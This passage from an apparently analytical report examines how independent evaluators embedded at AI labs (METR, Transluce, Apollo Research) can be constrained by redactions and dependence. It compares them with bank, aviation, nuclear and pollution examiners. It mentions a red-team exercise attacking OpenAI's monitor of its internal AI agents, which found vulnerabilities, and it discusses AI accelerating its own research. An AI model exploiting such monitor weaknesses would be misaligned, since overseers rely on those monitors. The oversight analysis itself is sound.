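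OpenAI must also review and approve Transluce's embedded staff, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Any company would want to check people who will read its secrets, but OpenAI could use the same power to keep out a known critic. If OpenAI decides what counts as a conflict, it may also worry more about an evaluator's ties to competitors than about ties to OpenAI itself.

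Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment and broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. OpenAI will receive Transluce's first report before publication, quite possibly while it is still deciding how much access to offer next. This timing is a problem even if Transluce does not soften its report, because readers who know the timetable may wonder whether it did.

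### METR's assessment of 5 November 2026

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic is the best example so far of what deep access can produce and how much of the result a lab may hold back. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI, because progress might outpace safety measures if AI systems can do much of this work themselves. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing Anthropic's staff and analysing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and use of AI.

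METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view.

The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 Anthropic's score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its method of analysis. It was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, which might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'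 are.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress has doubled and the causes add up, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. It found that AI could not yet on its own make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

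Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for these conclusions. METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, and people worried about AI should take it seriously, since a detailed account of how Anthropic sped up its research could help other developers do the same. But outsiders cannot tell whether each redaction was necessary for that purpose.

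METR negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it saw but could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

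With this table, readers can decide how much trust each conclusion requires:

- METR published its estimate from the benchmark index along with the uncertainty and the results of other methods. Readers can see that the figure is sensitive to the choice of method, although they can't rerun the whole analysis.
- The 80% figure is a judgement about causes. Estimates of algorithmic progress would be an obvious way to check it, but Anthropic redacted them.
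- METR also observed no bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) This may be the most alarming conclusion of all, and details of bottlenecks were among the redacted evidence, so readers have to rely on METR's word more than they do for the benchmark estimate.

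The table does not show whether the missing evidence would make readers more or less worried. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain how to combine it. So even readers with full access might have disagreed with METR, and the redactions prevent that disagreement from happening in public. METR acknowledges that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

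Much of the public will see a shorter version of the conclusion. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to "an independent monitoring group". Anthropic clearly benefits here from having a credible outside evaluator, and the evaluator clearly has a responsibility to explain what it could not show.

### Comparing the private and public versions

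METR's access also let it check whether Anthropic's public statements matched what the company believed internally. In August, Anthropic had stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR read a private version of the same report. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, according to Brinsa, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

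Anthropic's public statement was accurate by its own central estimate, but its wording made the situation sound less worrying than the underlying figures indicated. METR could not have found this discrepancy by testing through the public interface, and it was able to publish the criticism. An evaluator with good access can therefore help the public even when it has to leave out most of its evidence, because it can report when a lab's public account differs from its private one.

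METR reviewed the relevant section of Anthropic's August risk report at the same time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But it found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

### Where METR held back

The theories of dependence predicted that evaluators would censor themselves and leave almost no paper trail, but METR has provided an unusual amount of evidence by describing its own behaviour. In its spring 2026 pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it information about their internal models. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says in a note that METR depends on strong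 working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the process and some decisions made during it.

Any company could leave METR's pilot, for any reason, until it approved the release of its first piece of non-public information, and METR would not announce that it had left. This probably made companies more willing to take part, but readers can't tell whether any other company started and then withdrew. The companies with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to leave, so a report based on those that stayed could make the industry look safer than it is.

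METR also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it called subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were redacted without notice to readers. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments, for accuracy or to add information.

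METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". This could be good editing, since a careful author should cut such claims. It would be a problem if METR was more willing to keep weak claims that flattered a company, and we can't tell from its note whether it was. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. That probably helped it stay on good terms with all four companies, but customers and regulators would have found such comparisons useful.

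METR stands by its conclusions despite all this, and nothing in its note suggests that it changed any of them to please a company. It describes concessions on the process, the supporting detail and which claims to include. This fits the prediction that an evaluator would give way mostly on points its other audiences can't see. But METR could report only the restraint it noticed. If its staff had come to share the companies' view of which questions were worth asking, as Emerson's account of dependence suggests can happen, they would not have known to report it.

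By November METR had become more open about the pressure. In its assessment of Anthropic, it warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that the team member who had discussed a job with Anthropic had declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work.

### What METR published anyway

METR has nevertheless published a good deal of criticism of the labs that give it access. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) released two versions of the review because it expected Anthropic to change the public report in response to the review process. In the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*,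 METR still judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee attacked the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the live system, though METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found several new vulnerabilities.

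Both labs kept working with METR. Anthropic gave it much deeper access after the critical review in May. OpenAI made METR one of its embedded assessors less than a month after the report on OpenAI's monitoring, and preliminarily agreed to a second assessment of its monitors. This is the clearest evidence in METR's record against the prediction that critics would get fewer invitations and worse terms.

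How much it counts depends on how much these findings hurt the labs. A company may welcome a list of security holes, because it can fix them and say that outsiders helped. METR also agreed with Anthropic in November that the risk of catastrophe had been low, so its criticism concerned the quality of Anthropic's arguments more than the safety of its products. A much harder test would be a finding that a lab should delay a profitable model. METR has not published such a finding about a lab that hosts it, and nobody knows what would happen to its access if it did.

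### The case that METR cannot check Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier lab give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No", arguing that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

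METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Under the much stricter rules for financial auditors, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges argues from METR's disclosures that, by the same standard, it would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic.

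The auditing standard would be hard to apply because the field is so small. Many people who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them have worked, studied or lived with someone at a lab, and excluding them all could leave evaluators who are independent but easy to mislead. METR could still exclude people with close personal ties to someone at a lab from work on that lab, and it would give up far less this way than by withdrawing entirely. Moving to offices it doesn't share with lab staff would also help, at least with appearances.

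The staffing figures support Gyges. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks amount to about 27 weeks of one person's time, or a little over half a year. That was enough to study one question carefully, but it would not be enough to check whether a whole company keeps its safety commitments. The six people who now have employee-like access can do more, but they would still have to choose a few subjects, and Anthropic's staff would know far more about each one.

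The objection about authority is the strongest because METR can't fix it by behaving better. Anthropic invited METR and can end the arrangement if it dislikes METR's conclusions, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisors for that reason. Anthropic would get bad publicity if it ended the arrangement after a critical report. Removing the option altogether would take a law, or at least a contract with serious penalties for ending access early.

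Gyges further suggests that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks suspiciously like an attempt to evade oversight. The evidence for this is weaker. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced that it would have no veto over METR's reports, and a company whose main aim was to avoid scrutiny would have little reason to give up that power. Anthropic may be sincere even if METR could not stop it from doing something dangerous.

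METR claims less than Gyges's criticism implies. It said that the spring pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and it gave readers a similar caution about its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. It defends these exercises as useful steps towards a better system because they let companies and evaluators work out the mechanics before anyone writes binding rules. The disagreement is therefore partly about Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, in which he promised more than METR has said it can deliver.

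### The dispute over OpenAI's narrower terms

Mowshowitz's complaint about OpenAI is more limited. Altman promised evaluators the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI's pilot does not provide it. Mowshowitz is still glad the pilot exists, because OpenAI admitted outsiders voluntarily, it chose four credible organisations, and their investigations are worthwhile. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausibly true, but worries that OpenAI seems to be retreating from Altman's stronger promise, because its announcement didn't mention it. Some former OpenAI safety researchers have gone further and called the conditions unacceptable.

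OpenAI can reasonably argue that a first attempt should be small. A company that has never let outsiders read its training records needs to learn how to protect its secrets, and a limited pilot that works could lead to broader access. Transluce describes its six weeks as a first step of this kind. It also says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public transparency and oversight, and that it will continue its fully public research.

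Apollo Research has been more critical of the arrangement it joined. In September it argued that evaluators need the same access as employees, because tests of a finished model could not have caught problems such as an incident earlier in 2026 involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo said that problem arose much earlier in development. The next day it published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a lab's decisions. Less than two months later, Apollo accepted a pilot that, by its own account, did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

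Critics could take this as a sign of dependence, since an evaluator with better alternatives might have refused. If every evaluator accepts poor terms in the hope of better ones later, labs have little reason to improve them. But refusing would have left Apollo Research with no access to OpenAI's training records and nothing to report about them. Apollo answers that it did not accept the terms silently, and it describes its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. It used that right to criticise the pilot's scope during the pilot, and OpenAI had not ended the engagement as of 4 December. If Apollo cannot reach a verdict on one of the four claims, it can say so in its reports and explain which missing access was responsible.

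## Case histories of examiners who worked inside the firms they examined

Embedded AI evaluation has almost no history, but outsiders have examined powerful organisations from the inside for decades. Bank examiners have desks in the banks they supervise, and nuclear inspectors have offices in power plants. Boeing engineers approve parts of Boeing's aircraft designs on behalf of the US aviation regulator. In 2020, academics studied Facebook and Instagram alongside the company's researchers.

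| Examiner | Who grants access | Who pays the examiner | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics studying Meta | Meta | Their universities, while Meta paid for the study | The academics, though Meta could request limited changes |
| Resident bank examiners | The law | The Federal Reserve Bank of New York | The Federal Reserve, which keeps most findings confidential |
| Boeing's authorised representatives | Boeing, as their employer | Boeing | Findings go to the regulator, not the public |
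| Nuclear resident inspectors | The law | The regulator, which recovers its costs from plant owners | The regulator, which publishes most inspection reports |
| Embedded AI evaluators | The lab | Donors or the lab | The evaluator, though the lab can usually seek redactions |

### Meta's 2020 election research

In early 2020 researchers at Facebook (now Meta) proposed a joint study of how its platforms affected that year's US presidential election. They approached Social Science One, an organisation that helps academics get data from social media companies. Two professors from its advisory committees, Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, assembled a team of 17 academics including themselves. Meta had no say in whom they picked, according to *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024). But nearly all the recruits came from the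 same committees, so a sceptic could argue that Meta already knew and trusted them.

The team had stronger formal protections than many AI evaluators have today. It registered its hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, which makes it harder to drop an unwelcome result. On each paper, named academics had the final say when they disagreed with their Meta co-authors. The company could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*.

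Meta could also review finished papers, but it could request changes only to protect confidential or personal information or to meet its legal obligations. It asked for two revisions to the paper by González-Bailón and colleagues, one about how much data it held on users' race and ethnicity and the other about how many "strikes" a Facebook group had to collect before Meta made its posts less visible. Both look like corrections of fact, but the second doesn't obviously fit the permitted grounds, which suggests that a company can slightly exceed a narrow right of review without abusing it.

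Facebook (2020) promised not to pay the academics or restrict their questions or conclusions, and none of them took money for the project. But in the declarations that González-Bailón and colleagues published, nine of the 17 academics reported research grants from Meta, one reported paid consulting for it and one owned its shares.

Refusing Meta's money also limited the team's access to data. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them handle the raw data. This team declined, so Meta's researchers extracted the data and ran much of the analysis. The academics checked the code, watched through screen sharing and repeated some analyses on anonymised data. A company can give examiners employee-like access without putting them on its payroll, as Anthropic has done for the METR staff working there.

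The first four papers appeared in July 2023. In the experiments, changing what people saw on the platforms had a large effect on their experience there but did not shift their political attitudes. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, presented the papers as further evidence that Meta's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. The journal *Science*, which had published three of the papers, objected to this interpretation.

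### "Independence by permission"

The project also had an official observer, the communication scholar Michael Wagner, who was neither a Meta employee nor a member of the research team. He spent more than 500 hours in the project's meetings and held 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and the academic team. He concluded in *Science* that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but that the project was a poor model for future collaborations, writing that "independence by permission is not independent at all" (quoted in Times Higher Education, *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*, 2023).

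Those two conclusions are compatible because Wagner saw little sign that Meta had interfered with the findings. Its influence came earlier, when the team was deciding what to study and in which order. Wagner gave several examples in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*:

- Meta let the academics test existing options, such as showing posts in chronological order, but not invent new features that might reduce polarisation.
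- Meta's researchers suggested finishing the experiments first. They also told Wagner that they expected these papers to find the smallest effects. The experiments really were quicker to analyse, so the academics had good reason to agree, but the result was a first round of headlines that suited Meta.
- The authors of one paper asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that network data would have been possible, and that another paper in the project was using a different kind.

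Wagner couldn't tell whether the last of these was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees had said that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. An AI evaluator that relies on a questionnaire has the same problem, because it can ask only about what it already suspects. Embedded evaluators can do better if they can search the lab's records themselves.

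Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) stated that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". That fairly describes how they wrote up their results, but Meta controlled the data and which experiments were possible.

### A feed that changed during the experiment

The issue that later became the project's biggest controversy got little attention in Wagner's 2023 article or the first papers. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, an experiment led by the political scientist Andrew Guess compared users of Facebook's normal feed, which an algorithm orders, with users who saw the newest posts first. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed.

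During those three months, Meta made 63 temporary changes to the algorithmic feed to limit false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Guess's team had not reported these changes, even though they altered the feed that the team was comparing with the chronological one. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi's team estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24% from election day, 3 November, until early the following March.

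By a rough calculation, the emergency changes might explain between a fifth and a half of the reported difference, assuming that the two studies' measures are comparable. For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained 59, a gap of 41%. If the changes cut the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 (59/0.76) without them, and the gap would have been 22%. But only about 51 of the experiment's 91 days came after the election, and applying the cut to those days alone gives a gap of about 32%. The two studies defined untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge in election misinformation could also have affected their estimate.

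The original authors replied that their conclusions still stood. They said they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and had stated in the paper that a different algorithm might give different results. According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, thought the paper didn't need a correction but published an editorial so that readers would know about the problem.

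Meta said it had been open with the researchers about the changes. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, it had announced some publicly, but Wagner told Thorp that the team had not discussed them widely. The project's later work also makes Meta's answer look incomplete. González-Bailón and colleagues found that misinformation spread far less during the periods of aggressive moderation around the election. They add that the academic authors asked Meta for more details of the emergency measures and did not get them. One of those authors, David Lazer, said in an interview with Northeastern University that the team could not tell which measures had mattered.

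There is no evidence that Meta changed the feed to influence the study, and it had an obvious reason to change it during a disputed election. Graham (2024), who criticizes the arrangement in *Is big tech harming society?*, does not accuse the academics of misleading anyone. But Meta controlled both the study's data and the system under study, and academics still disagree about what this implies. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, reject the charge that they gave Meta control over how they coded their variables. Their critics answer in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes results hard to replicate.

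AI labs have the same double control. A lab can update a model, tighten its monitoring or give staff new instructions during an evaluation, so the evaluator may describe conditions that no longer hold after it leaves. OpenAI unintentionally created a version of this problem when it sent METR successive checkpoints of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A contract could require the lab to log and disclose such changes, and the evaluator could repeat a few tests unannounced some months later.

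### Bank examiners at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, supervises many of the largest Wall Street banks and stations examiners inside them. Unlike Meta's academics, these examiners don't need the company's permission, because the banks must by law give them the information they ask for. The New York Fed pays the examiners' salaries. Its findings are mostly confidential, since news of a problem could start a run on a bank.

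In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the bank had failed to see the financial crisis coming. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reports that Beim could ask anyone anything as long as the results stayed secret. He interviewed dozens of employees and wrote a 27-page report, which became public only because a commission investigating the crisis released it in 2011.

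Beim blamed the New York Fed's culture. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, and managers insisted on a consensus that weakened findings. Some staff thought the examiners who handled the relationship with each bank acted as gatekeepers and deferred to its management. One supervisor told Beim of seeing "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting the job. Senior officials asked Beim to remove this quotation, but Beim refused.

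Beim recommended hiring outspoken experts, even at the risk of getting "disruptive personalities". In October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years of experience helping banks follow the rules, and placed her at Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed fired her seven months later. Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in 2014.

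Many of the recordings concern a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander in January 2012. European regulators wanted banks to hold more capital against losses. Santander reduced the amount it needed by transferring shares in its Brazilian subsidiary to Goldman, which would hold them for a few years and then return them. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, put Goldman's fee at $40 million. He called the deal "legal but shady" because it made Santander look healthier than it might be.

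Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to tell the New York Fed about the deal and receive a "no objection". When the team raised this, a Goldman executive said the clause was for Goldman's own benefit, and the examiners moved on. One of them later worried that pressing too hard might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals. The team discussed sending a letter of concern that would not oblige Goldman to do anything, but it isn't clear whether they sent one.

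Segarra concluded from her examination that Goldman had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. In a 40-minute meeting a week before she lost her job, her boss repeatedly pressed her to change this finding. She offered to submit her evidence and let her superiors overrule her, but would not change the finding herself.

The New York Fed said it had fired Segarra solely for her performance, and it rejected the allegations about its supervision. Goldman considered her concerns mistaken, according to NPR's *Former Fed Bank Examiner Says Secret Tapes Show Fed Leniency*. A judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit because her claims did not fit the law under which she had sued, without deciding whether they were true. Some colleagues had found her abrasive, and Silva was cautious over the Santander deal partly because the New York Fed's general counsel had warned against claiming powers it did not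 have. The recordings don't settle why she lost her job, but they are better evidence that, nearly three years after Beim's report, some examiners still worried about upsetting a bank that was legally obliged to answer them.

### The Fed's response

Dudley and Beim both testified to U.S. senators in November 2014 (*Senate Hearing 113-570*). Dudley defended the New York Fed and said a bank supervisor was more like a fire warden than a police officer on the beat. Shortly before the hearing, the Federal Reserve Board in Washington announced reviews of whether examiners' dissenting views reached decision-makers. A committee led from Washington had also been taking over supervision of the largest banks, which reduced the New York Fed's control. Goldman reportedly tightened its rules on employees' trading after the recordings came out.

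The Fed's inspector general followed up in November 2016 and found that employees' willingness to share their views differed between regional Reserve Banks, and between teams at the same bank. If examiners with the same legal powers differ in candor from team to team, their candor must also depend on other things, including the managers who receive their findings.

An embedded AI evaluator has neither statutory powers nor a public employer, although Anthropic has compared METR with bank supervisors. An examiner at Goldman worried that the bank would stop volunteering early notice of unusual deals, but could still have demanded the documents. An AI evaluator that upsets a lab may lose all its access.

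The pressure on Segarra, however, came from her own superiors, and staff at an AI evaluator could face the same pressure. A METR employee inside a lab might find something alarming while METR's managers have to consider whether the lab will grant access next year. Evaluators could reduce this risk by letting staff attach a signed dissent to a report, or by having colleagues who don't deal with the lab decide disputed findings. AI evaluators are also generally free to publish, whereas Segarra had to break her employer's confidentiality for the public to hear her side.

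### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new aircraft design in the United States but has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it delegates much of the work to manufacturers' employees. Until 2009 the FAA appointed individual engineers at Boeing, who were on Boeing's payroll but answered to the FAA for this part of their job. Under the replacement system, Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing chose the engineers and they reported to Boeing managers. An FAA office of around 45 people oversaw about 1,500 of these "authorised representatives" at Boeing.

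In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in September 2020.

The committee obtained a survey that Boeing had conducted among its authorised representatives in 2016, while the FAA was certifying the MAX. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Those who felt pressure did not necessarily give in to it. The true figures could be higher or lower, because people who had felt pressure may have been more willing to respond, but fear of reporting it may have kept some from answering honestly.

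The report also suggests how pressure affected what the FAA learned. In 2013 Boeing staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function would lead to more certification work and more pilot training. They decided to present it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and an authorised representative agreed. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Some authorised representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

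The committee also criticised FAA management for overruling the agency's technical experts on other safety questions after Boeing objected. In both the Boeing and New York Fed cases, people above the examiners also yielded to the firm.

Boeing replied that it had learned hard lessons from the accidents, had cooperated fully with the investigation and had changed how it worked. The FAA said it would work with the committee on improvements. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve new authorised representatives at large manufacturers and assign them advisers they can speak to directly. Supervisors who harass or interfere with the representatives risk civil penalties.

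These changes did not end the problem. In 2021 the FAA interviewed a small sample of Boeing's representatives, and about a third described pressure or other obstacles to their independence. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the Act reported that a reorganisation at Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs.

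Boeing employs its authorised representatives, so they are more like the labs' own safety staff than like METR or Apollo Research. Outside evaluators often have to rely on what those safety staff tell them. When a lab's researcher tells an evaluator that a monitoring system works, the evaluator is in roughly the same position as the FAA was when it accepted a Boeing engineer's finding. The evaluator should ask whether the researcher's manager also has a launch date to meet, and whether the researcher could contact the evaluator without going through that manager.

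Embedded evaluators could come to resemble Boeing's system if labs began paying their salaries or deciding which individuals to accept. Accenture's contract with Anthropic and OpenAI's right to approve Transluce's staff are small steps in this direction, although Accenture and Transluce still control their own employees' careers. The number of examiners also matters. The FAA had one official for every 33 representatives, so it could check only a small part of their work. METR has only six people at Anthropic.

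### How often examiners fail

All three cases became famous because something went wrong or somebody leaked information. They are good evidence of how problems can arise when examiners work inside a firm. Meta's researchers steered the order of the papers, New York Fed examiners discussed whether they were pushing Goldman too hard, and Boeing's representatives kept quiet about a test. Anyone designing embedded evaluation should expect that the same could happen at an AI lab.

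Case histories provide almost no evidence of how often resident examiners become too deferential to the firms they examine. If regulators have 200 teams of resident examiners, a determined reporter may find one deferential team and publish the same shocking story whether there are two such teams or 100. Successful examination is also much harder to notice than failure, because it usually leads to a repair that nobody outside the company hears about. Statistical studies of bank supervisors can provide better evidence because they cover many examiners.

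### Nuclear resident inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors permanently at power plants in the late 1970s, and expanded the programme after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Each site normally has at least two inspectors. They watch the control room, walk through the plant and read maintenance records, and they can visit at night.

Resident inspectors at nuclear plants have a legal right to the access that Altman promised AI evaluators. NRC regulations require a plant's owner to give them free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. The owner pays for inspections through fees to the NRC, but can't choose the inspectors, reduce their pay or send them away. Inspectors must move to another site after a fixed number of years.

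NRC inspection seems to have worked at Fort Calhoun, a plant beside the Missouri River in Nebraska. Inspectors found that the plant's plans for a severe flood were inadequate, partly because they relied on stacking sandbags on top of floodgates. The owner disputed how serious this was, but in October 2010 the NRC issued a "yellow" finding, the second most serious of its four grades, and the owner improved the defences. The following June the river surrounded the buildings with about two feet of water, but the essential equipment inside stayed dry.

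The river did not reach the level the plant was supposed to withstand, so the old defences might have held too. Visiting specialists also carry out many of the NRC's engineering inspections, so the resident inspectors don't deserve all the credit. Even so, the inspectors reached a conclusion that was expensive for the owner, their managers backed them when the owner disputed it, and the owner had to act.

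The same system failed at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor. Only a thin inner lining held back the high-pressure cooling water. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors worked at the site. In autumn 2001 NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of the year, but the NRC let the plant run until February. The agency's inspector general concluded that the cost to the owner had influenced this decision.

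Because NRC inspectors had legal access and a public employer, the owner could not respond to criticism after Davis-Besse by ending the inspections. The NRC kept the plant shut for two years and placed it under a special oversight panel. But legal access and a public employer did not guarantee that inspectors would notice a problem, or that the NRC would act quickly on a suspicion.

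## Experiments and comparisons on who pays and who picks the auditor

The NRC's inspectors and Boeing's authorised representatives differed in who employed them, who paid for their work and what they could legally demand, so we can't tell from their histories which difference mattered. A better test would change who pays or picks the auditors in a single industry and check whether their reports were accurate. Economists came close to running such a test on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Other researchers have compared bond ratings, factory inspections and car emissions tests under different terms.

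### How plants in Gujarat bought clean reports

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by ordering outside environmental audits, the first such system in India. Each year, every plant with high pollution potential had to hire and pay an audit firm. The firm visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent its report to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

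The system had safeguards that AI evaluators might want. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and fresh certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the Board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that plants could still buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost around 40,000 rupees. Plants that reported a payment paid 24,000 on average, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

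Duflo and colleagues hired engineering colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements at the same places in the same plants. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. An auditor inventing a reading has good reason to choose that range, because the reading passes without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

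### The trial

The trial covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, that had to submit these audits. A lottery placed 233 of them under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Central pay.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
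- **Back-checks.** The engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. But auditors working under the new rules still reported that 39% of plants were just below the particle limit, while the colleges found 14% in that range.

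Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself, because honest firms might have been keener to join the new scheme and made it look better than it was. They found that the same firm was more truthful under the new rules, when the plant had neither chosen nor paid it and someone might check its work. It was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant than under the old rules.

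About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at those under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the researchers' own research centre, J-PAL, reports a 28% reduction and attributes it to both air and water pollutants. But in the original results, nearly all of the improvement was in water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

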